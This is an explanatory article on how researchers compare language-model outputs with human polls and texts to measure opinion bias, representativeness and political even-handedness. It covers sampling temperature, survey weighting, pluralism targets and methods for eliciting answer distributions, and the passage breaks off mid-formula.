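# Comparing Language-Model Outputs with Human Text to Measure Bias and Representativeness

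## What it means for a model's text to match people's views

Researchers compare language-model outputs with human text to find out whose opinions and whose tone a model reproduces. A language model is a program that predicts the next word in a text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained further to hold a conversation. Researchers give the model the same question or writing task many times and compare the results with people's answers or texts, which are called the human reference. An opinion distribution is the share of answers that falls on each option, for either the model or a group of people. Representativeness is how closely the model's distribution matches that of a stated population, such as adults in the United States.

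"Opinion" is shorthand when applied to a model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares models with US opinion polls without attributing opinions to the models themselves. It describes their outputs as reflecting the people who shaped the system, including the internet users who wrote its training text, the workers who rated its answers, and its designers.

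### How one question yields many answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" gets 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then samples, which means it picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Over many runs from the same opening, it will pick "all" first about 44% of the time.

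When a prompt (the text that the user gives the model) contains a survey question and ends where the answer letter should come, the next-token probabilities of the letters A to D give an opinion distribution. Researchers can also generate a few hundred answers and count how often each opinion appears, which is the practical method for essays or tweets. With both methods, the answers vary because the program draws repeatedly from one set of probabilities, not because different people hold different views, as in a poll. A result of "sixty per cent agree" therefore describes how a single model responds to one wording of the prompt.

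That figure also depends on a setting called temperature, written τ. The program divides each score *u* by τ before applying softmax, so that the probability of token *i* becomes

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at 100 all four words have a probability of 0.25. If the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, it produces the same text every time. In opinion research, a model might answer "agree" 60 per cent of the time and "disagree" 40 per cent at a temperature of 1. A temperature of τ raises the odds between the two to the power 1/τ, so the split becomes 69 to 31 at 0.5 and 98 to 2 at 0.1. Because the same model can look nearly unanimous at a low temperature,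 a share of answers is hard to interpret if the temperature isn't reported.

Some recent models no longer give researchers this choice, so they can only sample repeatedly at the temperature the maker has set. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers, and reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Sonnet 5 returns an error for any temperature other than the default.

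Given how language models are trained, there is little reason to expect in advance that their text will closely match a population's views. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide post-training into instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with suitable responses, and preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses in which someone has marked one as better. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, stresses that the defining aim of any language model is to approximate the distribution of human text. Post-training adds the aim of being helpful and less harmful. Neither aim is to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population. People who write a lot on the web are not a random sample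 of citizens, and a rater who picks the better of two answers may pass over the more typical one.

Base models and assistants also need different prompts. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared model-written tweets with those of real Twitter users. They gave base models an opening to continue ("In a tweet about [topic], it's said that:") and gave assistants a request ("Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet."). Both are default prompts, which show what a model writes when the prompt doesn't specify a speaker or point of view. A persona prompt adds an instruction to answer as a person with given traits, such as a Democrat or a conservative, to test whether the model can imitate that group.

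### Two meanings of "bias"

Researchers tend to call a difference between the model's distribution and the human one a bias. Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that some writers use the word as a plain description and others as a criticism. Danks and London use its older, neutral meaning, "deviation from a standard". The standard may be statistical, such as the true value in a population, or moral, so a finding of bias is incomplete until the researcher names the standard.

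Papers in this field differ on whether "bias" implies criticism. He et al. state in a footnote that they use the word for a systematic statistical tendency, without implying unfairness or prejudice. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) define bias as a preconceived negative attitude or stereotype towards particular groups, which makes the term a criticism. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) say a model has an issue bias when it consistently expresses one stance on an issue. This definition doesn't compare the model with humans, and because "neutral" counts as a stance, a model that reliably writes balanced essays also has an issue bias.

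The plainest usage is for "bias" to mean a systematic departure from a stated reference, and "unfair bias" to mean a departure that someone also judges wrong. A departure is not necessarily wrong. Röttger and colleagues found that 25 of their 212 issues concern crime or hateful ideology, including domestic violence and white supremacy, and they see good reason to want a consistently negative stance on these. If some of the public holds racist views, a model that never expresses them departs from the public, but few people would want that corrected. Santurkar and colleagues likewise say that a closer match on their own measure is not always desirable, and they offer the measure as a probe rather than a target to optimise.

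A model's text can match people's views perfectly and still be unfair. Resnik lists three statements about nurses, all statistically true in present-day America: a nurse is a kind of healthcare worker, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first two are acceptable grounds for guessing who is a nurse. But in many contexts it is unacceptable to use the third, for example to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if that is statistically true. Training on text alone gives a model no basis for telling these statements apart. Resnik's larger thesis, that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as developers now build them, is deliberately provocative, but the example does not depend on it.

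The two senses also differ in actual measurements. In *BOLD*, Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021) took sentences from English Wikipedia, cut each one off after six to nine words ("A flight nurse is a registered") and had language models finish them. The original endings provide a human counterpart to each machine continuation. The 23,679 prompts cover 43 groups in five domains: profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. The researchers tested two early models, GPT-2 and BERT, and a third called CTRL in three writing styles. Before scoring the texts, they replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ", so that the names themselves could not affect the scores.

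For professions, the paper labels each text male or female by its most strongly gendered word, then averages the ratio of male to female texts over four occupational fields. The ratio was 2.29 for Wikipedia's sentences, 3.18 for GPT-2's and 1.25 for BERT's. BERT is more biased than GPT-2 if Wikipedia is the reference, because its ratio is further from Wikipedia's, but it is the closest of all the sources, including Wikipedia, to an even split between men and women. Two of the three CTRL styles also fell below Wikipedia's ratio, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that most of the models show a larger social bias than Wikipedia in every domain. However, the counts are small, since only 6.57 per cent of the texts received a male or female label.

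A model's text can be more negative than human text about every group, which complicates comparisons of tone. In *BOLD*'s gender domain, where all the prompts concern actors, a classifier judged whether each text portrayed the person favourably. Wikipedia's sentences were unfavourable to men in 7.4 per cent of cases and to women in 5.8 per cent. For GPT-2 the figures were 27.9 and 33.0 per cent. Most of the increase is common to both sexes, but the change relevant to fairness is that women fared five points worse than men in GPT-2's text, after faring slightly better in Wikipedia's. Dhamala and colleagues define a biased model as one that produces negative or stereotyped text disproportionately often against some group or idea. They do not count negative text about fascism as bias, and they found it undesirable that fascism did not get the smallest share of positive text.

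### Stance and valence

Stance is the position a text takes on an issue, whether for, against or neutral. Valence is how positive or negative the feeling expressed in the text is. Negative text about fascism is also against fascism, but stance and valence often differ. He et al. illustrate this with two statements in favour of wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. One expresses pride, calling every mask "a badge of honor", and the other expresses grief over people who went without, with "lives lost, dreams deferred". The statements have opposite valence but the same stance, so a survey question on mask rules could not distinguish their authors.

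| | Positive valence | Negative valence |
|---|---|---|
| **For masks** | Pride in protecting the community | Grief over deaths that masks might have prevented |
| **Against masks** | Joy at seeing faces again | Anger at being ordered to cover up |

The statements against masks in the table are invented, but all four combinations occur in ordinary argument. A researcher who infers stance from valence will misclassify the grieving statement as opposing masks. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model sounds like a group because it takes the same stance. A model could agree with a group on every poll question and still write about the subject more cheerfully than anyone in the group would.

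Sentiment scores are easy to mistake for measures of stance. *BOLD* measures sentiment with VADER, which uses a word list and added rules to rate a text from −1 to 1 by the feeling its words usually carry. *BOLD* counts scores of 0.5 and above as positive and −0.5 and below as negative. An admiring obituary can score low because it is about death. For this reason, *BOLD* also uses a classifier for regard, which is how favourably a text portrays its subject. Regard is closer to stance, but it concerns a person or group rather than an issue.

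### Purposes, history and the choices every comparison makes

Researchers make these comparisons partly to audit widely used assistants. Röttger and colleagues give the example of a popular model that writes negatively about AI regulation whenever users ask for a text about it. This could plausibly sway those users and, in time, public opinion, and they cite experiments in which machine-written texts changed readers' attitudes. Researchers also want to judge whether a model can stand in for survey respondents. As Santurkar and colleagues recount, this idea gained ground when several research groups found that a model could mimic some tendencies of a group, such as which presidential candidate its members would vote for, if it was told a person's party or other traits.

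Whether a gap between a model's text and people's views is a problem depends on which of these purposes the comparison serves. An auditor may be content that an assistant never defends racial discrimination. Someone who wants simulated survey respondents would count the missing answers as an error, because some people in the population do hold racist views and the results would leave them out. The auditor will care most about default prompts, while the person simulating respondents will care most about persona prompts.

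The methods have changed with the models. Before *BOLD*, one test set for bias in generated text consisted of 60 handmade prompts. *BOLD* took thousands of natural openings from Wikipedia, which suited models that could only continue a text. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues turned to opinion polls, using 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Experts had worded the questions and, more importantly, many kinds of people had already answered them. By 2025 Röttger and colleagues had objected that multiple-choice questions bear little resemblance to what users ask an assistant, and had built 2.49 million writing requests from phrasings in real chat logs. These requests were more realistic, but the comparison with people was much more limited, covering US voters' views on only 20 of the 212 issues.

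A comparison depends on four choices: the human reference, the way of eliciting text from the model, the score, and the interpretation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant writes more cheerfully about mask rules than people do. The people could be Twitter users, newspaper columnists or volunteers who write to order, and these groups will differ in mood. The researcher then chooses a temperature, a number of repeats, and a prompt with or without a persona. Next, a scorer has to assign a valence to each text, and a formula has to reduce the two distributions to one distance. The researcher can interpret the gap only after these steps, by asking whether it comes from the model's training or from the kind of text requested, and whether it is unfair to anyone. Each choice constrains the later ones. If the reference is tweets, the model should write tweets, and the scorer has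 to be accurate on both human and machine tweets. Any remaining gap is between the model and the people who tweeted about masks, who may not resemble the public.

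## Choosing the human group or text to compare with

Researchers choosing a human reference often treat two decisions as one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) separates the question of whose judgments define success from the question of what the model should do when those people disagree. The first is mostly a matter of data. The second depends on what the model is for, and matching the right people's judgments perfectly can still be the wrong goal.

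### Surveys and their weights

For a claim about a whole population, the best reference is a probability survey, which selects people at random so that every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen. Santurkar and colleagues took their human answers from 15 such polls by the Pew Research Center, most with about 100 questions and thousands of respondents.

Even a random selection is lopsided by the time the answers come in, because some kinds of people respond more readily than others. Pollsters correct for this with weights. Suppose half of all adults are under 50, but only 300 of a poll's 1,000 respondents are. Each younger respondent then counts as 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 people, and each older one as 0.5/0.7 = 0.71. If 70 per cent of the younger respondents and 40 per cent of the older ones favour a policy, the raw share in favour is 49 per cent and the weighted share is 55.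 A researcher who compares a model with the raw share is six points out before the model has produced a single answer. Santurkar and colleagues write the weighted distribution for a question *q* as

D(q) = Σₕ wₕ F(h, q)

where F(h, q) is the answer of respondent *h* and the weights wₕ add up to one. If a survey comes without weights, every respondent gets the same one.

Weighting reduces precision. In the example, the 1,000 interviews give about the same precision as 840 equally weighted ones. Weighting also corrects only imbalances the pollster has measured. If the young people who agree to take part trust the government more than those who hang up, counting them 1.67 times does not remove the error. This kind of error can grow as fewer people respond, and *Recalibrating the Compass* (Peng and Yang, 2025) describes a steady decline in response rates. Respondents may also give the answer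 they think is respectable, a problem that Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge in Pew's panel. A model that matched such a poll on racial attitudes would express more tolerant views than the public holds.

Polls also give less precise estimates for small groups. In a poll of 5,000 people, a religious group that makes up 2 per cent of the population has about 100 respondents, so its figures have a margin of error of roughly ten points, against 1.4 for the whole sample. A five-point gap between a model and that group may be due to sampling error alone.

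Since multiple-choice answers carry no valence, a comparison of tone needs things that people have written.

### Posts and reviews

People who post on social media choose themselves, and some post far more than others, whereas a pollster chooses the respondents and counts each one once. Peng and Yang see scale and immediacy as the strengths of social media posts, but they note that posts often can't be interpreted as clearly as answers to a survey question.

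Self-selection can greatly distort the comparison. Suppose a population is split 50/50 on a new rule, and each opponent posts about it three times as often as each supporter, so 75% of the posts are against the rule. A model that matches the population, with half its texts in favour, will look 25 points too favourable when compared with the posts. A model with only a quarter of its texts in favour will look unbiased, even though that is 25 points below the population's level of support.

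More generally, if a share *p* of the population opposes the rule and each opponent posts *r* times as often as each supporter, opponents write pr/(pr + 1 − p) of the posts. With *r* = 3, a population that supports the rule three to one appears evenly divided.

Counting each author once corrects for opponents posting more often than supporters, but not for a larger share of opponents posting at all. If 10 of 100 supporters and 30 of 100 opponents write one post each, opponents make up 75% of both authors and posts, although they are only half of the population. Detecting this bias requires outside information about the people who don't post, such as a survey.

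The same applies to mood. If people write about a rule mainly when it has annoyed them, a model whose output matches the public's average mood will look too cheerful compared with their posts. This seriously weakens any claim that a model's tone is "too positive", because people with mild feelings are likely to be missing from the posts. Posts are still the right reference for narrower questions, such as whether a model's tweets resemble those of Twitter users.

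Product reviews suffer from self-selection too, since buyers who find a product merely adequate have little reason to review it. But unlike most texts, reviews usually come with a star rating from the writer, which gives the researcher an independent check on the scorer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, cites evidence that model-written book reviews are overwhelmingly positive, and suggests reviews on the website Goodreads as a distribution to match. The comparison would need to use the same books, because Goodreads reviewers mostly pick books they expect to like.

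### Texts by authors of known background

Researchers often have to guess who wrote a tweet or review. Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, avoided this problem by using college application essays, which come with information about the applicant. The essays came from 35,789 applicants to the University of California and 10,619 applicants to an engineering school at a private university. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write about 26,000 documents in response to the same essay questions, and compared style using a program that counts punctuation and kinds of words, such as verbs, articles and long words.

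The researchers first identified the stylistic features that differed between groups of applicants. On most of these features, the machine essays were closer to those of men, of students with a college-educated parent, and of students from postcodes where rich and poor people are more often friends. For gender, the machine essays were closer to men's essays on 66 to 79 per cent of the features, depending on the model and the university.

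Alvero and colleagues then compared all the features at once by finding each machine essay's "twin", the human essay with the most similar profile. At the private university, 80 per cent of all applicants had a college-educated parent, compared with 96 per cent of those who wrote the GPT-3.5 twins. At the public university, the figures were 44 and 46 per cent. Alvero and colleagues also write that the applicants who wrote the twins were more often women than applicants as a whole, but their figures show this in only one of four comparisons, GPT-3.5 at the public university.

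A finding of this kind identifies the human group closest to the model, but that group may still be very different from it. On many single features, the machine essays differed more from all the human essays than men's essays did from women's. The machine essays also varied less than the human ones, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to 1.2 to get more variety. The results therefore support the claim that the model writes most like privileged students, but not the stronger claim that it writes like them. The public university sample contains only Latino applicants from California, so it can't represent American students, let alone American adults.

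### The training data

Researchers can also compare a model's outputs with its training text to see whether the model has reproduced that text or departed from it. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), base models partly match the opinions in their training text. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models from two companies resembled much the same groups of Americans, and suggest that the models learned from similar pools of internet writers.

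Researchers usually have to make assumptions about a model's training data because companies rarely publish it. Wikipedia or a public crawl of the web is only a stand-in. Companies also rarely identify the people who rated an assistant's answers.

### Date, language and AI-written answers

The answers of a model released in 2026 may differ from those in a 2020 poll because public opinion has changed since the poll. This is most obvious for questions about a sitting president, but attitudes to vaccines and AI also change over time. Careful researchers state when the human answers were collected and, where possible, leave out questions whose subject has changed.

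Santurkar and colleagues limit their conclusions to the United States because their questions are in English and their respondents live there. If the questions were translated into Spanish, researchers would still have to choose which Spanish speakers to compare with, since those in Mexico, Spain and Texas have different politics. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating country, language and culture as interchangeable.

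Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also had to ask whether people actually wrote the text used as the human reference. Alvero and colleagues could rule out AI-written essays because their last applicants had applied by 1 November that year. Researchers can't rule out AI writing in essays or online survey answers collected today. Peng and Yang report a rise in bots and careless respondents on online survey platforms, and real participants can also paste questions into a chatbot.

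This contamination makes models look more human than they are. If a fraction *c* of the supposedly human answers come from the model under test, or from one much like it, the measured gap shrinks to (1 − c) times the true one. Suppose 50 per cent of people's answers and 75 per cent of the model's are favourable. If the model wrote a fifth of the human sample, the favourable share of that sample rises to 55 per cent and the gap falls from 25 points to 20. If the model's answers are more uniform than people's, contamination also makes the human answers look more uniform. Researchers therefore have to choose between old texts that are certainly human and recent ones that may not be. The older texts are usually safer for comparing tone, because a few years matter less for tone than for presidential approval.

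### Whether a match is desirable

Santurkar and colleagues offer their data as a way to probe models, not as a target to optimise. One reason is that a model that closely matched people's opinions could copy their prejudices. Another is that no model can match everyone by default, since moving closer to Democrats on abortion means moving further from Republicans. They also worry that models that adopt each user's outlook could deepen polarisation.

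The case against matching is strongest on matters such as racism. If a tenth of a population holds a racist view, a model that matches the population will express that view to about one in ten users who ask. Those users see only one answer, so they can't tell that it is a minority view. A consistent stance against racism is plainly better for an assistant. It is harder to decide which other issues should get a fixed stance, because a developer who can fix a model's stance on white supremacy can also fix its stance on taxes. If the developer published a list of these issues, outsiders could at least dispute it.

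*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values. Under Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of views that a public finds acceptable, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it faithfully adopts a particular perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a stated population does. A representativeness score measures this third kind. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate all three by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their imaginary population, 50 per cent want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want one with exemptions and 20 per cent want no change. The last row of the table applies a rival target, even-handedness, to the same question.

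| Target | What a successful model does |
|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Sets out all three positions in its answer |
| Steerable pluralism | Reasons consistently from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives the three answers in 50, 30 and 20 per cent of runs |
| Even-handedness | Writes equally good essays for and against the expansion |

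Overton pluralism makes most sense for advice. Someone deciding how to care for an elderly parent is better served by seeing the main options than by getting one of them at random. This target still needs a human reference to establish which positions to include, but not how common each one is. Sorensen and colleagues propose surveying people, grouping their answers, and then polling again to see which ones enough people consider reasonable. A badly chosen list creates false balance by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Showing how much support each view has would help, although Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models were poor at this. Developers can now train models directly for Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to present several views.

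Steerable pluralism suits users who know which perspective they want, such as a novelist writing a character or a debater preparing for an opponent. A model that can express only one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. But steering can produce stereotypes. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can respond strongly to a group's name while exaggerating how much that group differs from others, so a change in the output isn't evidence that the output is accurate.

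The best case for distributional pluralism is its use in research. A social scientist who wants to test a questionnaire before paying for a real survey needs a model that gives unpopular answers in their true proportions. Models can partly learn to do this. Jo trained a small model on Pew's questions and measured its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen. But when Jo trained the model in a similar way on answers from a quiz show, it lost some of its ability to write creatively. This is a reason to build a separate model for simulations instead of retraining the general assistant.

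### Even-handedness as a rival target

The companies that make the most widely used assistants have chosen a goal that doesn't refer to any population. OpenAI's stated aim in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is for ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction. Like Röttger and colleagues, OpenAI prefers realistic requests to multiple-choice questions. Its test has about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Another model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

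OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and a moderate amount on charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's replies in real use show any political bias, but that total includes replies on non-political subjects such as recipes and spreadsheets. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, refers to this evaluation and gives no new scores.

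In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic made the same request from two opposing sides, for instance about Democratic and Republican healthcare policy, and had a model judge whether the two replies were equally helpful. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of cases, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.

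These figures come from companies testing their own products, with their own models as judges, although Anthropic has published its questions and instructions so that others can repeat the test. Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a judge, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 per cent of replies. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that, where the two disagreed, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had requested. The score therefore depends on whether the definition of even-handedness includes such pairs.

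Even-handedness also differs from presenting the range of views. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness but acknowledged the other side in only 34 per cent of its replies. A model can pass by arguing well for whichever side the user requests, so the test is closer to measuring steerable pluralism.

The best argument for even-handedness is that a model can treat users with opposing politics alike without anyone first deciding whose opinions it should copy. Even-handedness may also earn users' trust. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted. The weakness of even-handedness is that someone has to decide which positions form a pair. Helping both sides equally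 is appealing when the topic is tax rates, but much less so when it is whether vaccines cause autism. Both companies also started from American politics, and Anthropic gives every pair the same weight, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic.

Even-handedness and representativeness can conflict. If 70 per cent of a population supports a policy, an assistant that splits its answers evenly is 20 points away from the public. An assistant that matched the public would be stating political opinions as its own, which OpenAI counts as a fault. Anthropic has trained Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. A low representativeness score for such a model may mean that its developer succeeded in making it even-handed. Such training also makes representativeness harder to measure, because answering a survey question requires giving the kind of opinion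 that the model has learned to withhold.

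## Getting a distribution of answers from a model

Researchers have three main ways of getting an opinion distribution from a model. They can read the next-token probabilities of the answer letters, collect many complete answers and count them, or ask the model to state what percentage of people would choose each option. The choice matters because the same model can look fairly close to a population by one method and worse than random guessing by another.

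### What each method measures

Santurkar and colleagues used token probabilities to get the distribution of answers, and many later studies did the same. The researcher renormalises by dividing the probability of each answer letter by the sum for all the letters. If A has a probability of 0.30, B 0.15 and C 0.05, the sum is 0.50 and the opinion distribution is 60, 30 and 10 per cent. One query gives the whole distribution without sampling error. But in this example, renormalising discards the other half of the probability, which was assigned to openings such as "As an AI" that might have led to a refusal.

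Token probabilities can also be concentrated almost entirely on one answer. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, put pairs of yes-or-no questions to a small assistant whose weights anyone can download and run. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. If these were poll results, the public would be nearly unanimous. Kang recommends checking the spread before treating such numbers as survey results.

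Many current models, including GPT-6 when it reasons, don't return these probabilities. Microsoft's documentation also lists them as unsupported for OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. Researchers can still read them from open-weight models.

Repeated sampling works with any model and, if each run is a new conversation, shows what users would receive. If the true share in favour is 60 per cent, 25 runs give a margin of error of about 19 points and 500 runs about 4. When the model has to reply with a single letter at a temperature of 1, sampling only estimates the token probabilities, so it has the same faults. The two methods give different results when the model writes or reasons before answering, because the most probable first token often doesn't match the full answer.

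Studies have set the temperature anywhere from 0 to 1, with 0.7 a common compromise, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). Researchers also need to check that the service they use applies the setting, or they could report a temperature that the model never used. For example, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores any temperature a user sets for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

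Stated percentages measure the model's knowledge of a population. An assistant that never takes a side on abortion may still report accurately how Americans divide over it. If it overstates support for one side, it has made a factual error about Americans, which isn't evidence that its own answers lean that way. Stated percentages can therefore help someone pilot a questionnaire, but they can't replace an audit of what the assistant tells its users.

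### Which method comes closest to human answers

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the methods on US polls, cross-national polls and a new survey about books. They told each model which group to represent, such as Democrats, and in some runs also gave it that group's real answers to five similar questions. For sampling, they had the model write 30 answers in a single reply, which isn't the same as collecting one answer from each of 30 separate conversations.

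They measured the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It equals the fraction of answers in one set that would have to change to match the other. Lower numbers are better, and giving every option the same share scored 0.363.

| Model | Token probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
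| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | no figure | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Stated percentages came closest to the human distribution for every model, while token probabilities did worse than giving every option an equal share. Much of GPT-4's error came from overconfidence, since adjusting the temperature of its token probabilities cut the distance from 0.550 to 0.273. The same adjustment barely helped Llama 3. Sampling error accounts for part of the gap between the 30 answers and the stated percentages, because even 30 draws from the human distribution itself would score 0.115.

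In a simpler experiment, Meister and colleagues asked models to simulate a biased coin and gave the probability of heads in the prompt. The probabilities the models assigned to the tokens for heads and tails were far from the values in the prompt. The models came much closer when they wrote out a series of 30 flips or stated the percentages. Meister and colleagues call the difference between describing a distribution and producing one the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". They suggest that researchers ask models for the percentages and then use an ordinary random-number generator to draw the simulated answers.

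Even the best method cannot replace a poll. On the US polls and the book survey, GPT-4's stated percentages scored 0.204, while crowd workers guessing other people's answers scored 0.250 (lower is better). The model was only moderately better than the crowd workers, whose guesses, as Meister and colleagues point out, nobody would publish as a survey of public opinion.

A much larger test broadly supports the ranking. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) generated 32 million answers with eight methods and ten open-weight models, giving each model the traits of real survey respondents in the United States and Germany. Stated percentages had a lower total variation distance than first-token probabilities, by 0.22 for voting in the 2017 German election and by 0.30 for 2025. The 2025 result is especially useful because the models are unlikely to have seen that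 survey in training. For the 2016 US vote, the difference was only 0.03 and not statistically significant. Having the model reason before it answered did not consistently help.

Ahnert and colleagues also presented the options in four ways: with and without letters, each in the original and reversed order. They scored agreement between the resulting answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), first-token probabilities scored 0.27 and stated percentages 0.60. Forcing the model to output exactly one of the listed options was the most stable method, at 0.74, although a different method matched groups best.

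### Refusals and invalid answers

Assistants sometimes decline to answer, discuss both sides or give an answer that fits none of the options. Suppose that in 100 runs a model agrees with a statement 45 times, disagrees 15 times and refuses 40 times, while 60 per cent of people agree and 40 per cent disagree. If the researcher drops the refusals, the model agrees 75 per cent of the time and looks 15 points more favourable than people. If the researcher keeps the refusals in the total, the model agrees 45 per cent of the time and looks 15 points less favourable.

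Studies handle refusals and other invalid answers differently. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, drew 500 answers per question and marked any that matched no option as invalid, like non-response in a human survey. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid answers as wrong when predicting individuals, but left out whole runs with more than 10 per cent invalid answers when comparing groups. Excluding those runs can favour models that refuse only on the hardest questions. The safest practice is to report the refusal rate for each question and show the result with and without refusals.

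Researchers can reduce refusals by telling models to answer. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) told models that they "must pick one of the answer options" and reply only with its label, because models rarely gave valid answers otherwise. But this instruction changes what the study measures, because an assistant that would normally present both sides of an argument has to choose one. Earlier work that Ahnert and colleagues cite found that demanding a clear stance can change which option a model picks.

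Many questionnaires list "don't know" or "refused" as an ordinary option, so layout can affect abstentions just as it affects other answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) put ambiguous questions to a model with "unknown" in each of three positions. The model chose "unknown" 92.6 per cent of the time when it came first and about 95 per cent of the time otherwise. The overall effect was small, but on 7.8 per cent of the questions the model switched between answering and abstaining solely because the option had moved. When Rupprecht and colleagues removed the refusal option, the answers of some smaller models shifted weakly towards the middle of the scale, while those of the larger models barely changed.

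### Census questions and the letter A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) presents the most serious challenge to reading opinions from token probabilities. It tests 43 base models and assistants, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, on 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey. It compares their responses with the 2019 answers of about 3.2 million people.

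People's answers to these questions vary greatly in how evenly they are spread. The question about sex divides respondents almost equally, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked about giving birth in the past year. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this spread with normalised entropy. For a question with *k* options and shares pᵢ, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

Normalized entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every option gets an equal share. The entropy of people's answers varied widely between questions. Each base model's entropy was about the same for every question, and larger models tended to have higher entropy. The content of the questions apparently had little effect on the models' answers.

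The researchers shuffled the answer options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They tried every order for most questions, but only a limited number for questions with more than six options and for OpenAI's models. On a question with k options, a model that responded only to content would pick the letter A in 1/k of cases. The researchers defined "A-bias" as the difference between the actual share and 1/k, and found it in all the models. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning did not remove it. Reversing the order of "male" and "female" changed which sex GPT-2 seemed to over-represent.

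When the researchers averaged each base model's answers over the different orders of the options, the distributions were almost uniform, with an entropy close to 1 on every question. A model that always answers "A" also produces a uniform average, because each option is labeled "A" equally often, so this result is not evidence of balanced opinions.

A small calculation shows what shuffling can and cannot repair. Suppose a model picks A regardless of content in a fraction *b* of cases, and otherwise chooses a given option with probability *p*. Averaged over all orders, that option's share is

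b/k + (1 − b)p

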